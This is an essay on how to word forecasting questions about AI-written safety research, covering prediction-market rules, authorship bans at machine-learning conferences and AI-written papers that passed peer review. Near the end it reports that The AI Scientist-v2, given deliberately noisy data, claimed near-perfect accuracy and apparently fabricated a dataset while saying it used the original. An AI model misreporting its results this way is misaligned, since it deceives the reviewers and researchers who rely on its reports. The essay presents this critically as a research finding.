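# Writing resolution criteria for forecasting questions on AI-authored safety research

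## What a resolution criterion must do

A forecasting question is a question about a future fact, which people answer with probabilities or estimates that someone later scores. "Will it rain in London on 1 March?" becomes a forecasting question when its text specifies whose rain gauge to use and how much water counts as rain. Forecasters call that text the resolution criteria, the written rules that determine which outcome the question gets, from what source and by what date. The resolver, which can be a person, a panel, a platform or a program, applies the rules and declares the outcome. The question has then resolved, and the forecasters who gave a high probability to what happened score better.

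Forecasters would like to predict when AI systems will write alignment and safety research, and how much of it. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and safety research is the wider effort to keep them from doing serious harm. The interest follows from a larger forecast. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at 60% or more that AI research and development with no human involvement arrives by the end of 2028. He means a system that could plausibly build its own successor.

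If anything like that is coming, it matters a good deal whether safety research speeds up too or stays at the pace of the people who do it now. A growing number of AI-authored safety papers, meaning papers that an AI system mainly produced, would be evidence that AI is starting to do safety research. The evidence would be imperfect, because companies can keep their best automated safety work in-house, and many weak papers would raise the count without making anyone safer. So the value of the forecast depends heavily on how carefully someone writes the question.

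### Who decides the outcome

Metaculus is a forecasting site where people enter probabilities and earn scores instead of placing bets. Its staff compare resolution criteria to a legal contract, and only its administrators can resolve a public question. They can resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. Ambiguous means the facts remain unclear, for example because reports conflict or the expected data never appear. Annulled means the facts are clear, but the criteria didn't cover them or relied on an assumption that failed. Nobody receives a score in either case. Administrators may also annul a question that has no workable way to resolve as No. An example is "Did an AI secretly write one of the safety papers accepted in 2027?", because a confession would resolve it as Yes, but the lack of one wouldn't show that the answer is No. For the few questions it considers most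 important, Metaculus names a resolution council, a person or group with authority to decide the outcome.

Manifold traders bet mana, a play currency that can't be converted to cash. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, anyone may create a market, traders buy Yes or No shares, and the price of a Yes share represents the crowd's probability. The creator resolves the market and may use personal judgement, with moderators intervening only in exceptional circumstances. A market on AI-authored papers is therefore partly a forecast of how its creator will interpret "authored". The creator can also resolve a market to a percentage if the answer falls between Yes and No. Moderators and staff can resolve it N/A, which cancels the market, returns the mana traders put in and takes back any profit from shares they sold early. Metaculus moderators, by contrast, review questions before they open. According to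 the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, most vague submissions to Metaculus need substantial rewriting, and many questions there still resolve ambiguously.

Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade such contracts for real money. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, each contract's terms contain the rules for its outcome and name the source of the information, and the company's markets team determines the outcome. Usually one side gets a dollar per contract and the other gets nothing, but according to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*, some markets may pay out at the last fair price or split 50–50. In *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, Shepstone adds that a committee of the board can rule on disputed outcomes, though traders have no formal appeal, and that Rule 6.3(c) lets Kalshi settle an unresolvable market at its last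 traded price.

Kalshi used that rule in February 2026, on a market about who would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show. Traders had bet more than $47.3 million on it. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage, but Cohen (2026) reported in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo was ambiguous* that nobody could tell whether she was singing along. That mattered because Kalshi's rules excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument, according to *It's Not on the House* by the law firm Steptoe. Kalshi paid 26 cents to holders of Yes and 74 cents to holders of No. Its rival Polymarket, whose rules relied partly on what credible news outlets reported, resolved the same event as Yes and paid the full dollar. One Kalshi trader complained to the federal regulator, seeking $3,700. The word "author" is at least as open to dispute as "perform". For example,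 people could disagree about whether an AI counts as an author if it drafted the text of a safety paper but ran none of the experiments.

Expert panels are different because the organisers choose the forecasters as well as the questions. The largest current example for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts. The organisers resolve questions with outside data when they exist, such as the best score on a mathematics benchmark. Otherwise, they can use the panel's own later answers, so that an expert in 2025 forecasts what share of the panel will agree with some statement in 2030.

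Metaculus' annulment and Manifold's N/A both cancel a question that the resolver cannot settle. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a 2021 essay for the research group Rethink Priorities, Juan Gil calls this invalidation and points out that forecasters who worked on such a question usually get no reward, and that those who see the risk coming may stay away. An arbiter can avoid cancelling by deciding according to the spirit of the question, but then forecasters have to predict the arbiter's judgment. Gil mentions a remedy from Augur, a prediction market on the Ethereum blockchain, where traders could buy a contract that paid out if the question proved invalid. Others could take a high price on that contract as a warning about the wording.

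### How the wording goes wrong

*AI Forecasting Infrastructure* (Terraform and Goldhaber, 2019) introduced a dictionary of AI terms for question writers, a council of researchers to settle hard cases, and a database of 76 questions about AI progress. The database came with a list of the ways such questions fail, based partly on the project's own attempts to write them. Questions about AI-written safety papers can fail in all of these ways.

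The most obvious flaw in a resolution criterion is ambiguity. "Will an AI write an alignment paper by 2028?" leaves open whether "write" includes turning a researcher's results into prose. Two careful readers who expect the same things to happen could answer 99% and 20% because they interpret the word differently.

A question can also be clearly worded but lack an instruction for something that later happens, which the list calls underspecification. Manifold's *Will a paper solely authored by an AI research agent...?*, a market on whether such a paper would collect 100 citations by the end of 2025, required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In the comments, a trader quoted a plan by the team behind The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that generates whole papers, to withdraw any paper that reviewers accepted. The word "published" probably covers that case. But a question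 on whether an AI-written safety paper will "pass peer review" would need to say whether a paper counts if it is accepted and then withdrawn.

A question resolves spuriously when an outcome fits its wording but not its intention. The list gives the example of a question about loss of life in the contested South China Sea, which could resolve yes if a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. The equivalent here might be a researcher who does all the work on a safety paper and adds a chatbot to the byline as a joke.

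A question has a trivial pathway when most of the uncertainty lies in something largely unrelated to what it was meant to measure. One example from the list is a forecast about the best AI player of the video game Dota 2, which depended on whether OpenAI would decide to build another one. For AI-authored papers, the obvious candidate is editorial policy. A trader on Manifold's *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write an original article and get it accepted in a prestigious Philosophy journal?* expected that journals would still refuse submissions from AI systems in 2028. A Yes would then require an academic to pose as the author, risk their career and later confess. A forecaster who accepts that argument is mostly predicting whether any academic will do this.

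Thresholds can also be badly chosen. The date by which AI could do 100% of jobs may be very different from the date for 99.999%, because a few odd occupations might be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. Asking when every safety paper will be AI-authored has the same flaw, since one person who keeps posting their own papers to a preprint server could make the answer "never". Asking whether there will be even one AI-authored safety paper sets the threshold too low, because on a loose definition the answer is almost certain and the forecast is uninformative.

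Gil divides flawed questions into ambiguous, misaligned and uncompelling ones. Uncompelling questions are too dull to attract volunteers, which is a risk for any question that involves counting papers. A misaligned question may have clear criteria, but they track the wrong thing. Gil's example is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the market resolved No because the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which the department would not give. A question that counts a safety paper as AI-authored only if the AI's developer confirms it could likewise resolve No even if an AI wrote the paper.

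Gil also warns that people may influence the outcomes they bet on. In a Polymarket contract on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, someone went to his live stream, tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and offered more. If any AI-written preprint counts, a trader who holds Yes shares can produce one in an afternoon of prompting, so the criteria need a standard of venue or quality that traders can't easily meet just by spending time and money.

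Gil sees a trade-off between clarity and alignment. Tight criteria leave the resolver no freedom to rescue a question whose wording doesn't match its intent, while looser ones let a trusted arbiter follow the intent. This trade-off is unusually sharp for AI authorship because the facts anyone can check quickly, such as a byline or a publication date, reveal little about who did the research.

### A test for a good indicator

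Allan Dafoe, in a research agenda on AI governance that the 2019 database project took as a model, gave a compact test. Let E be the important event and Y the event that the question resolves Yes. A good indicator satisfies

P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1.

The question should almost certainly resolve Yes (Y) if the important event (E) happens, and No if it doesn't. For safety research, E might be that AI systems do a substantial share of the work, at a standard that experienced researchers accept. A conference ban on AI authors lowers P(Y | E), because AI could be doing most of the research without appearing on any byline. Joke bylines and mass-produced preprints lower P(not Y | not E), because they can trigger a Yes when E hasn't happened.

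The two numbers determine how a forecast of Y relates to a belief about E:

P(Y) = P(Y | E) × P(E) + P(Y | not E) × P(not E).

The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through a case of this in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and the outcome would depend on which scenario its panelists picked in 2030. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance of picking it if it doesn't. The expert should then put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 0.90 × 0.23 + 0.20 × 0.77, or about 36%. A reader who took 36% as the expert's probability of rapid progress would overstate that probability by more than half.

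Running the formula backwards recovers the belief, provided the reader knows both conditional probabilities:

P(E) = [P(Y) − P(Y | not E)] / [P(Y | E) − P(Y | not E)] = (0.36 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.23.

In the pure form of the trivial pathway, Y is equally likely with and without E, so the bottom of the fraction is zero and the forecast carries no information about E. In titotal's example, even a "rapid" verdict from the panel would leave only a 57% chance (0.207 divided by 0.361) that progress had really been rapid. The rarer the event, the stricter "near 1" has to be. If an event has a prior probability of 5% and an indicator scores 95% on both halves of the test, a Yes raises the event's probability only to 50%.

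The actual LEAP question asked panelists to estimate what percentage of their colleagues would choose "rapid", which is not a probability. The report presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress until titotal's criticism led the team to correct it. At least one experienced forecaster admitted misreading the question, which was three and a half pages long including its scenarios. Long criteria close loopholes only if forecasters read and understand them.

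The LEAP team defended the design by arguing that nobody can check an expert's accuracy on a question that has no agreed answer. That seems right, so some kind of proxy is unavoidable here too. titotal would add a plain question about what the expert believes alongside the scoreable ones, and Gil suggests asking about several precise proxies at once. For AI-authored safety research, either approach is probably better than looking for one perfect question, though each extra question leaves forecasters less attention for the others.

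### Six blanks to fill

Any question that counts AI-authored safety papers has to settle six things. If the question writer leaves one undecided, the resolver will have to decide it after the forecasts are in.

| Blank | What the text has to settle |
|---|---|
| Authorship | What makes a paper AI-authored: a name on the byline, a statement by the humans involved, or some share of the text or the work |
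| Autonomy | How much of the research, from choosing the problem to writing up, the AI must do without human decisions |
| Venue | Which outlets count: preprint servers, forums, workshops, main conferences, journals |
| Verification | Who checks the claim of authorship, and on what evidence |
| Topic | What makes a paper safety research, and who rules on borderline cases |
| Denominator | The total set of safety papers against which the AI-authored ones count |

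The choices constrain one another. A byline test is easy to verify but barely measures how autonomously the AI worked. The same topic rule has to apply to the AI-authored papers and to the denominator, the total number of papers in the field, or the share means nothing. The denominator is easy to forget because a raw count looks like a complete answer. But 300 AI-authored papers are a tenth of a field that publishes 3,000 and a thirtieth of one that publishes 9,000, and AI may have caused the field's growth.

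Web searches of Metaculus and Manifold found no live question that counts AI-authored alignment papers, though search indexes lag both sites by months and could miss a recent one. The closest existing questions, both on Metaculus, specify authorship and venue but don't limit the topic to alignment. *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published...?* covers any topic accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). It runs to the end of 2027 and stood at 63% in June 2026. *When will an AI-written paper first get published in a top 50 scientific journal* covers journals in any science and had an estimate of November 2027 in the same month.

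Topic gets more attention in Manifold's *Will an AI alignment research paper be featured on the cover...?*, a market about journals of the rank of *Nature* and *Science*, which resolved No for 2024. Its creator allowed the market to resolve to a probability if people could not agree whether the best candidate was an alignment paper. But a paper written entirely by humans could have qualified. Human-written papers also count in Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability...?*, which covers 2021 to 2026 and comes closest to supplying a denominator. In October 2024, the median forecast for the six-year total on arXiv, the field's main preprint server, was about 6,970.

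Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, which stood at 11% in March 2026, is mainly about autonomy. Three judges, agreed on in advance, are to review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026 and decide for each whether an AI agent carried out the whole project after receiving a single high-level goal. The sample goal in the criteria is an alignment problem, whether narrow training can make a language model broadly misaligned, but the market covers all AI research. A forecaster also could not combine its result with the preprint total to estimate how many safety papers AI wrote, because the share of autonomous work among 20 leading papers from one month may differ from the share among thousands of safety preprints posted over six years.

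## Questions that ask whether an AI is listed as an author

The easiest way to define AI authorship in a forecasting question is by the byline, the list of authors printed on a paper. Kalshi ran a market that did this in 2025, and Metaculus has a nearly identical question running to the end of 2027. Neither requires anyone to work out what the AI did. But conference organisers decide who can be named on a byline, and two of the three conferences in these questions have written rules against listing an AI.

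### The Kalshi market and the Metaculus question

Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025* (2025) would resolve Yes if NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR published a paper before 1 January 2026 that "lists an AI as an author". Preprints did not count, and the three conferences were the sources for the outcome. The market opened on 17 June 2025, drew $30,382 in trading and resolved No.

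The Kalshi market opened after the May 2025 deadline for NeurIPS, the last of the three conferences to take submissions. Researchers had therefore already submitted almost every paper that could have produced a Yes, including its author list, and traders were mostly guessing at information already in the conferences' databases. Kalshi barred trading by the conferences' employees and by anyone who held material non-public information. The latter restriction would presumably cover a researcher who had listed a chatbot as an author on a submission and was awaiting a decision.

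The wording does not mention workshops, the smaller meetings attached to a conference, or specify whether "lists" refers to the printed paper or the conference website. These gaps matter because three AI systems (the AI Scientist, Carl and Zochi) produced papers that passed peer review in 2025, so a question about AI-written papers might have resolved Yes in the same year that this one resolved No.

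Metaculus' question is about a paper "with an AI as an author", which a hurried reader could take to mean a paper that an AI wrote. The forecast fell from 80% in September 2025, with 95 forecasters, to 63% in June 2026, with 118.

### What the conferences allow

NeurIPS and ICML both explicitly exclude AI authors. In its 2025 policy, NeurIPS told researchers who wanted to list a large language model (LLM) as an author that only humans were eligible. The NeurIPS handbook for 2026 also covers agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It states that "agents and LLMs cannot be authors" because the person submitting takes responsibility for the work (NeurIPS, 2026). In its 2026 call for papers, ICML stated that "LLMs are not eligible for authorship" and warned that it would reject without review any submission that broke its policies.

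ICLR's position is less clear. In its 2026 policy, ICLR says that even when an LLM produces an entire piece of research, "we still require a human author for accountability". This rules out a paper that lists only an AI as author, but doesn't expressly rule out one that lists an AI alongside a human. In its 2027 *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, ICLR requires authors to describe their use of AI in a separate section and holds them responsible for the content, but doesn't say whether an AI can be an author. A researcher who wanted to list an AI as an author would have the best chance at ICLR.

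The submission system would still make it hard to list an AI as an author. All three conferences use OpenReview, a website that handles submissions and reviews, and require every author to have a profile or account. ICML required all accounts to exist by the abstract deadline. For its 2027 conference, ICLR warns that a new profile without an institutional email address can spend up to two weeks in moderation. ICLR also limits each author to 20 papers and requires anyone listed on three or more to review at least six, so a model listed by several research groups would soon be required to review papers.

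The reasons for these bans have little to do with how good AI is at research. In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals, which holds that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, considers systems that can do research independently and concludes that even these do not qualify as authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible. Getting better at research would not make an AI easier to hold responsible, so progress in AI does not by itself weaken the case for a ban.

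### Why the byline mostly measures policy

For a byline question to resolve Yes, several things have to happen in order:

1. Someone has a paper good enough for one of the three conferences.
2. The humans involved decide to name an AI as an author, although they could leave it out.
3. They get the AI's name into the submission form before the author list closes.
4. The organisers allow the name, or fail to notice it.
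5. The paper appears with the name still there, and the resolver finds it.

Only the first step depends on research ability, and that ability need not be the AI's, because a human could write the whole paper and list a chatbot as an author. The other steps depend on people's choices and the conference's rules.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let E again be the important event, that AI does a substantial share of research at an accepted standard. Suppose the chance of a Yes is as follows:

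| | If E has happened | If E has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| A conference allows AI authors | 90% | 60% |
| All three conferences ban them | 5% | 3% |

The 60% is high because somebody would probably list a chatbot as a joke or a courtesy if the rules allowed it. The small figures in the bottom row account for errors and deception. Lifting the ban raises the chance of a Yes by 85 percentage points when E has happened, while E raises it by 2 points when the ban is in force.

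A No under the ban is therefore almost no evidence about E. Someone who thought E was 50% likely beforehand should afterwards think it 49.5% likely (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.97)). If a conference had allowed AI authors, the same No would lower that estimate to 20%. Kalshi's No for 2025 is much closer to the first case, so it provides very little evidence about whether AI could do publishable research that year.

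The same table can be used to interpret the Metaculus forecast. Take a forecaster who is certain that E will happen in time, and let q be the probability that at least one conference allows AI authors. Then

P(Yes) = 0.90 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q).

A forecast of 63% implies that q is about 68%. That seems high for conferences that were still restating their bans in 2026. Some forecasters may be relying on the gap in ICLR's rule, and others may expect a lenient resolver or may never have looked up the rules. The September 2025 forecast of 80% would imply that q was about 88%.

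### How it could still resolve Yes

The most straightforward way for an AI to be listed as an author is for a conference to change its rules, but little time is left for that. ICLR 2027 stopped accepting new authors on 11 September 2026, and NeurIPS 2026 closed its author lists earlier that year. If the conferences keep to their usual calendar, only ICML 2027 and NeurIPS 2027 can still take new submissions and publish them before 2028. At least one of them would have to drop or stop enforcing its 2026 ban on AI authors.

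Researchers disagree about whether an AI can be an author, most visibly in mathematics. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, affirms that authorship is human. According to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, several mathematicians declined to sign because they think an AI that generates a valid proof should sometimes be credited as its author. The blog defends the declaration's position as a political statement and doesn't claim that it follows from the concept of an author. If that is right, a later committee could decide differently, and forecasters would have to predict its decision.

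A conference could also list an AI as an author by mistake. Reviewers at these conferences cannot see authors' names, so the organisers would have to catch it. They might miss it and remove the name a week after publication. NeurIPS can also revoke a paper's publication status for violations of its ethics code. Neither the Kalshi wording nor the title of the Metaculus question makes clear whether a paper that briefly listed an AI would count. Kalshi's market was also due to close early if the event occurred, so it might have paid out before the correction.

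Someone could instead hide the AI behind an invented human name. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids fake identities and reserves authorship for the "individuals" who contributed significantly. If the deception succeeded, the byline would look like an ordinary human one, so the question could resolve Yes only after a confession. A trader raised this problem about Manifold's market on philosophy journals. Even after a confession, traders could argue over whether a paper "lists an AI" when no reader could have known.

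More often, an AI does the work for a human who puts their own name on the paper. Under a byline test, such a paper doesn't count, however much of the research the AI did.

Finally, a generous resolver might accept a byline that comes close to listing an AI. *What does generative AI mean for science*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a February 2026 physics preprint by four theoretical physicists and Kevin Weil, an OpenAI employee. The preprint listed Weil "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which the physicists had used extensively. Some people called this the first time an AI tool had been listed as an author, though read literally, the byline names Weil as the fifth author. This paper could not have counted anyway because it was a preprint, but a conference paper with the same byline would be hard to judge. One extra sentence in the criteria, saying whether such a byline counts, would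 prevent that.

### "Written by" and "listed as"

Two older Metaculus questions show the difference between asking when an AI will write a paper and asking when one will be listed as an author. The first asks when an AI-written paper will first appear in a top-50 scientific journal, as ranked by Scimago, which scores journals by their citations. The second, *When will a computer program be listed as an author in journal...?*, is about the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the subject. The median forecast dates for both questions moved much earlier between early 2025 and mid-2026.

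| Date of forecast | AI-written paper in a top-50 journal | Computer program listed as author in the *Annals* |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 29 June 2029 | 3 May 2030 |
| August 2025 | 19 September 2028 | 6 November 2029 |
| June 2026 | 12 November 2027 | 27 December 2028 |

The top-50 median moved about nineteen months earlier and the *Annals* median about sixteen. In January 2025 the top-50 median was almost four and a half years away, and by June 2026 it was less than a year and a half away. A little under half of the top-50 shift had happened by August 2025, when the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from December 2025 to June 2033. By June 2026 that range had narrowed to between August 2026 and May 2030.

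The top-50 question had 22 forecasters in January 2025 and 23 in June 2026, according to Metaculus, while the *Annals* question went from 29 to 32. With so few forecasters, a handful of people changing their minds could account for much of the movement. Wording alone also can't explain the gap between the two questions' dates, since fifty journals offer far more chances than one.

The probability for the conference question fell from 80% to 63% even though, over the same months, the forecast date for an AI-written paper moved closer by most of a year. Part of the fall is due to the passage of time, because conferences took place without an AI author and fewer remained before the deadline. Forecasters may also have learned about the bans. Either explanation would let the two forecasts move in opposite directions while AI got better at research. The *Annals* question makes these explanations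 less certain, because it is also about whether an AI is listed as an author, and its date moved closer.

With "written by", the resolver has to find out who did the work and decide how much human help is too much. A paper can qualify with only human names on it, so a ban on AI authors doesn't block a Yes. With "listed as", the resolver needs only the first page of the paper. Metaculus has tried a third approach in Metaculus' *When will the New York Times publish an article that it claims* (2024), where the newspaper must claim or acknowledge that the article is 100% written by AI. The three tests give different answers in the cases where the byline and the work come apart:

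| Wording | AI did the work, only humans on the byline | Humans did the work, AI on the byline |
|---|---|---|
| "Listed as an author" | No | Yes |
| "AI-written" | Yes, if someone can establish it | No |
| Publisher "claims or acknowledges" it | Yes, if the publisher admits it | No, unless the publisher makes a false claim |

Most AI-written safety papers would probably fall in the first column, at least while conferences ban AI authors. The publisher test is a compromise that relies on a public statement and doesn't require an AI to be formally listed as an author. But the publisher has to know that an AI wrote the paper and be willing to admit it, and "100%" would exclude a paper in which a human fixed one paragraph.

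On 20 November 2026, according to Revue21's *Maths et IA*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI model Claude. The June forecasts on the *Annals* question came before this announcement. Such a proof is clearly good enough for the journal, so a forecaster updating today would have little reason left to doubt that AI can produce work at that level. They would still need to ask whether anyone will submit such a proof to the *Annals*, how long refereeing will take, and whether the editors would print a model's name.

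### Claude, OpenAI and papers without authors

Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026, in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, that Anthropic lists Claude as the author of mathematics papers while OpenAI signs them as a company. Earlier, in May, Computational Complexity described OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem, a question about points in a plane that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The paper's only author was "OpenAI". A reader then commented that Anthropic had announced its own disproof of the same conjecture, with Claude as an author.

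OpenAI's choice has a precedent in physics. A paper on the Higgs boson had "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line and the names of nearly three thousand people at the end. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argued that the result was the whole company's achievement and that nobody should single out the people who happened to prompt the model and check the proof. Fortnow agreed in this case, though he thought a published version should name everyone who worked on the model.

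OpenAI is a company, so a paper with its name in the byline does not "list an AI", even if OpenAI's model found the whole proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs of the same theorem in complexity theory within hours of each other in late November. If each company kept to its usual practice, a byline count would include Anthropic's paper and leave out OpenAI's, purely because the companies write their bylines differently.

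On the night of 5 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers with no authors' names on them, Revue21 reported. A count of AI bylines would have included none of them. If a company released safety research in the same way, a forecaster who had correctly predicted a large amount of AI-authored work could be scored as wrong.

Fortnow suggests that a released model becomes a tool, so a researcher who uses a single prompt to solve an open problem should disclose the AI's role but need not add its maker as an author. He also imagines an AI mathematician that takes no prompts, reads papers and occasionally writes its own. He would name the person who built it as the author. If researchers adopt that convention, an AI could do all the work on a paper and not be listed as an author, even if the conference doesn't ban AI authors.

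### What bylines are good for

Despite these problems, people use the test, mainly because it takes little time to apply. A resolver can search the author lists of three conferences in an afternoon, though they would have to exclude humans named Claude. The lists are public, so anyone who doubts the outcome can repeat the search. The resolver also never has to decide whether an AI that ran the experiments but didn't choose the topic did "most" of the work.

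In an Astral Codex Ten discussion of a forecasting question about an "AI song", one reader wondered whether the term covered a human composition with an AI voice, or a song whose first draft of lyrics came from an AI. Their estimate ranged from about 80% to 5% depending on the answer. A byline test removes nearly all of that spread, because people who disagree about what AI authorship means can still agree on whether an AI is listed as an author.

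Accepting more venues would help with the bans but make the criteria less clear. Manifold's *Will a Large Language Model be listed as an author...?*, which ran to the end of 2025, accepted any reputable peer-reviewed conference or journal, so a Yes did not depend on three sets of organisers. The creator kept the right to decide which venues were reputable, which was probably necessary because many journals will publish almost anything for a fee. Traders, who put the probability at 30% in April 2025, therefore had to forecast both whether a model would be listed and whether the creator would consider the venue reputable.

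A byline question also makes sense if people want to know whether machine learning conferences will come to recognise AI systems as authors. The Kalshi wording suits that purpose well, but the answer is a poor guide to how much safety research AI does.

Question writers could learn a little more from bylines by looking at submissions instead of published papers. ICLR will announce its 2027 decisions on 9 December 2026 and then reveal who wrote each submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones. A question about whether any submission lists an AI as an author wouldn't depend on acceptance, and ICLR's 2027 policy doesn't expressly forbid listing one. The answer would show whether researchers want to credit their AI systems when nobody has told them they can't. A single joke submission could still make the question resolve Yes, so it would be better to ask how many submissions list an AI,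 counting only those that the reviewers accepted or scored above a stated mark.

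## AI-written papers that passed peer review

In 2025 three companies announced that their AI systems had written papers that passed peer review, in which other researchers judge a submission before a conference or journal accepts it. Sakana AI's system was The AI Scientist-v2, the Autoscience Institute's was Carl, and Intology's was Zochi. Each company called its result a first, which was possible because they meant slightly different things by "AI-written" and by "passed".

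These papers are better test cases than AI bylines for a question about what AI can do, because none of the announcements depended on a conference agreeing to list an AI as an author. But the answer still depends on which venues count and how far a paper must get in their review process.

### Workshops, main conferences and journals

Anyone can post a preprint with little or no review. Workshops review submissions, but the bar is fairly low because researchers use them to present preliminary results. Main conferences are much more selective, and in machine learning they have the prestige that journals have in most other sciences. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) puts typical acceptance rates at 60–70% for workshops and 20–30% for main conferences.

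Acceptance rates at individual venues can fall well outside those ranges. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* article about Sakana's system, gives rates of 70% for the workshop Sakana chose and 32% for the main ICLR conference that year. ACL (2025), the leading conference on language processing, accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions to its main programme and another 1,392 for *Findings*, a companion publication for sound papers that miss the main programme. Its student research workshop accepted 104 of 323.

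| Venue in 2025 | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| ICLR workshop chosen by Sakana | 70% |
| ICLR main conference | 32% |
| ACL student research workshop | 32% |
| ACL main conference | about 20% |
| ACL main conference and *Findings* together | about 37% |

The student workshop accepted the same share of submissions as the ICLR main conference, though presumably from a weaker pool. Naming the conference and track therefore defines a tier better than an acceptance rate does. A criterion such as "accepted at ACL" omits the track, so the resolver has to decide whether *Findings* counts.

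Acceptance is also one of several stages. Reviewers first score the paper. A senior reviewer or organiser then weighs their comments in a meta-review, and the organisers decide whether to accept it. Authors usually present an accepted paper as a talk or a poster, and a main conference publishes it in its proceedings, the permanent collection of its papers. Papers can drop out during this process, as one did after the ACL student workshop accepted it. Many workshops publish no formal proceedings, which leaves authors free to submit a fuller version to a conference later.

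### The AI Scientist-v2 and the missing decision

The AI Scientist-v2 uses existing language models to propose ideas on a broad topic, check them against a database of published papers, write and run experiment code, make figures and draft the paper. Sakana and its university collaborators submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomes negative results. The organisers and ICLR's leadership had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

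In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave their system the workshop's theme, and it came up with about 20 ideas. They then changed its instructions to steer it towards practical fields such as agriculture and finance, which produced about 20 more. From these they picked three ideas, ran the whole process several times on each, read the finished papers and submitted the best one for each idea. They report that nobody edited the ideas, code, results or text.

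Sakana's original announcement mentioned only that people supplied the topic and picked three papers. A resolver relying on it would not have known about the 40 ideas or the repeated runs, which appeared in the April technical report. According to the contribution statement in the preprint of the *Nature* article, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), team members also tailored the system to the workshop and checked the code of the papers they considered.

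Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They argue that they could have skipped it by sending every paper to the reviewers, which they didn't want to do. That seems a fair defence of the claim that AI wrote the papers. It doesn't help a forecaster much, though, because the chance of at least one success depends on how many papers the makers generate and how carefully they choose among them. If each submission has an independent probability *p* of acceptance, the chance that at least one of *n* gets in is

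1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of a system's papers has a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 14% with three submissions and 64% with 20, the most that ICLR's 2027 rules allow one author. So forecasting whether any AI-written paper will get in partly means forecasting how many will be submitted. Asking what share of AI-written submissions get in would be more informative, but the resolver would need a record of the rejections, and companies have little reason to publish one.

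Sakana did publish its failures. Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists the scores that reviewers gave each paper out of 10:

| Subject of the paper | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Detecting crop pests with deep learning | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
| How wrong labels in training data affect a model's confidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

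The training-penalty paper, which reported that the penalty didn't work, ranked in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two missed the acceptance bar at a workshop that accepted 70%, so they were presumably among the weakest third, even though a human had picked them as the best of several runs. The pest paper also shows how noisy reviewing is, since one reviewer gave it a 7, the same score the successful paper got.

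Good scores were weak evidence of sound research. Sakana's team inspected the code behind the successful paper and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, which could make the results unreliable. The overlap does not come up in either of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues printed. The team also worried that readers would misunderstand which part of the network the penalty applied to, and one of those two reviewers did. The other chose a confidence rating that meant they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper. The team concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

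Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes a later test in which the computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues gave The AI Scientist-v2 data with enough added noise to make near-perfect accuracy impossible. The system still reported 95% accuracy, and sometimes 100%. In some runs it had apparently made up a dataset while stating in the paper that it had used the original. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper would have trouble catching that.

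Accounts differ on whether the workshop "accepted" the successful paper. Sakana AI had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that did well, because researchers had not settled whether AI-generated work belongs in the same venues as human work. The organisers therefore never wrote a meta-review, and Sakana acknowledged that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said it would in all likelihood have been accepted. The *Nature* article describes the paper in one place as having passed "the first round of peer review" and in another as accepted.

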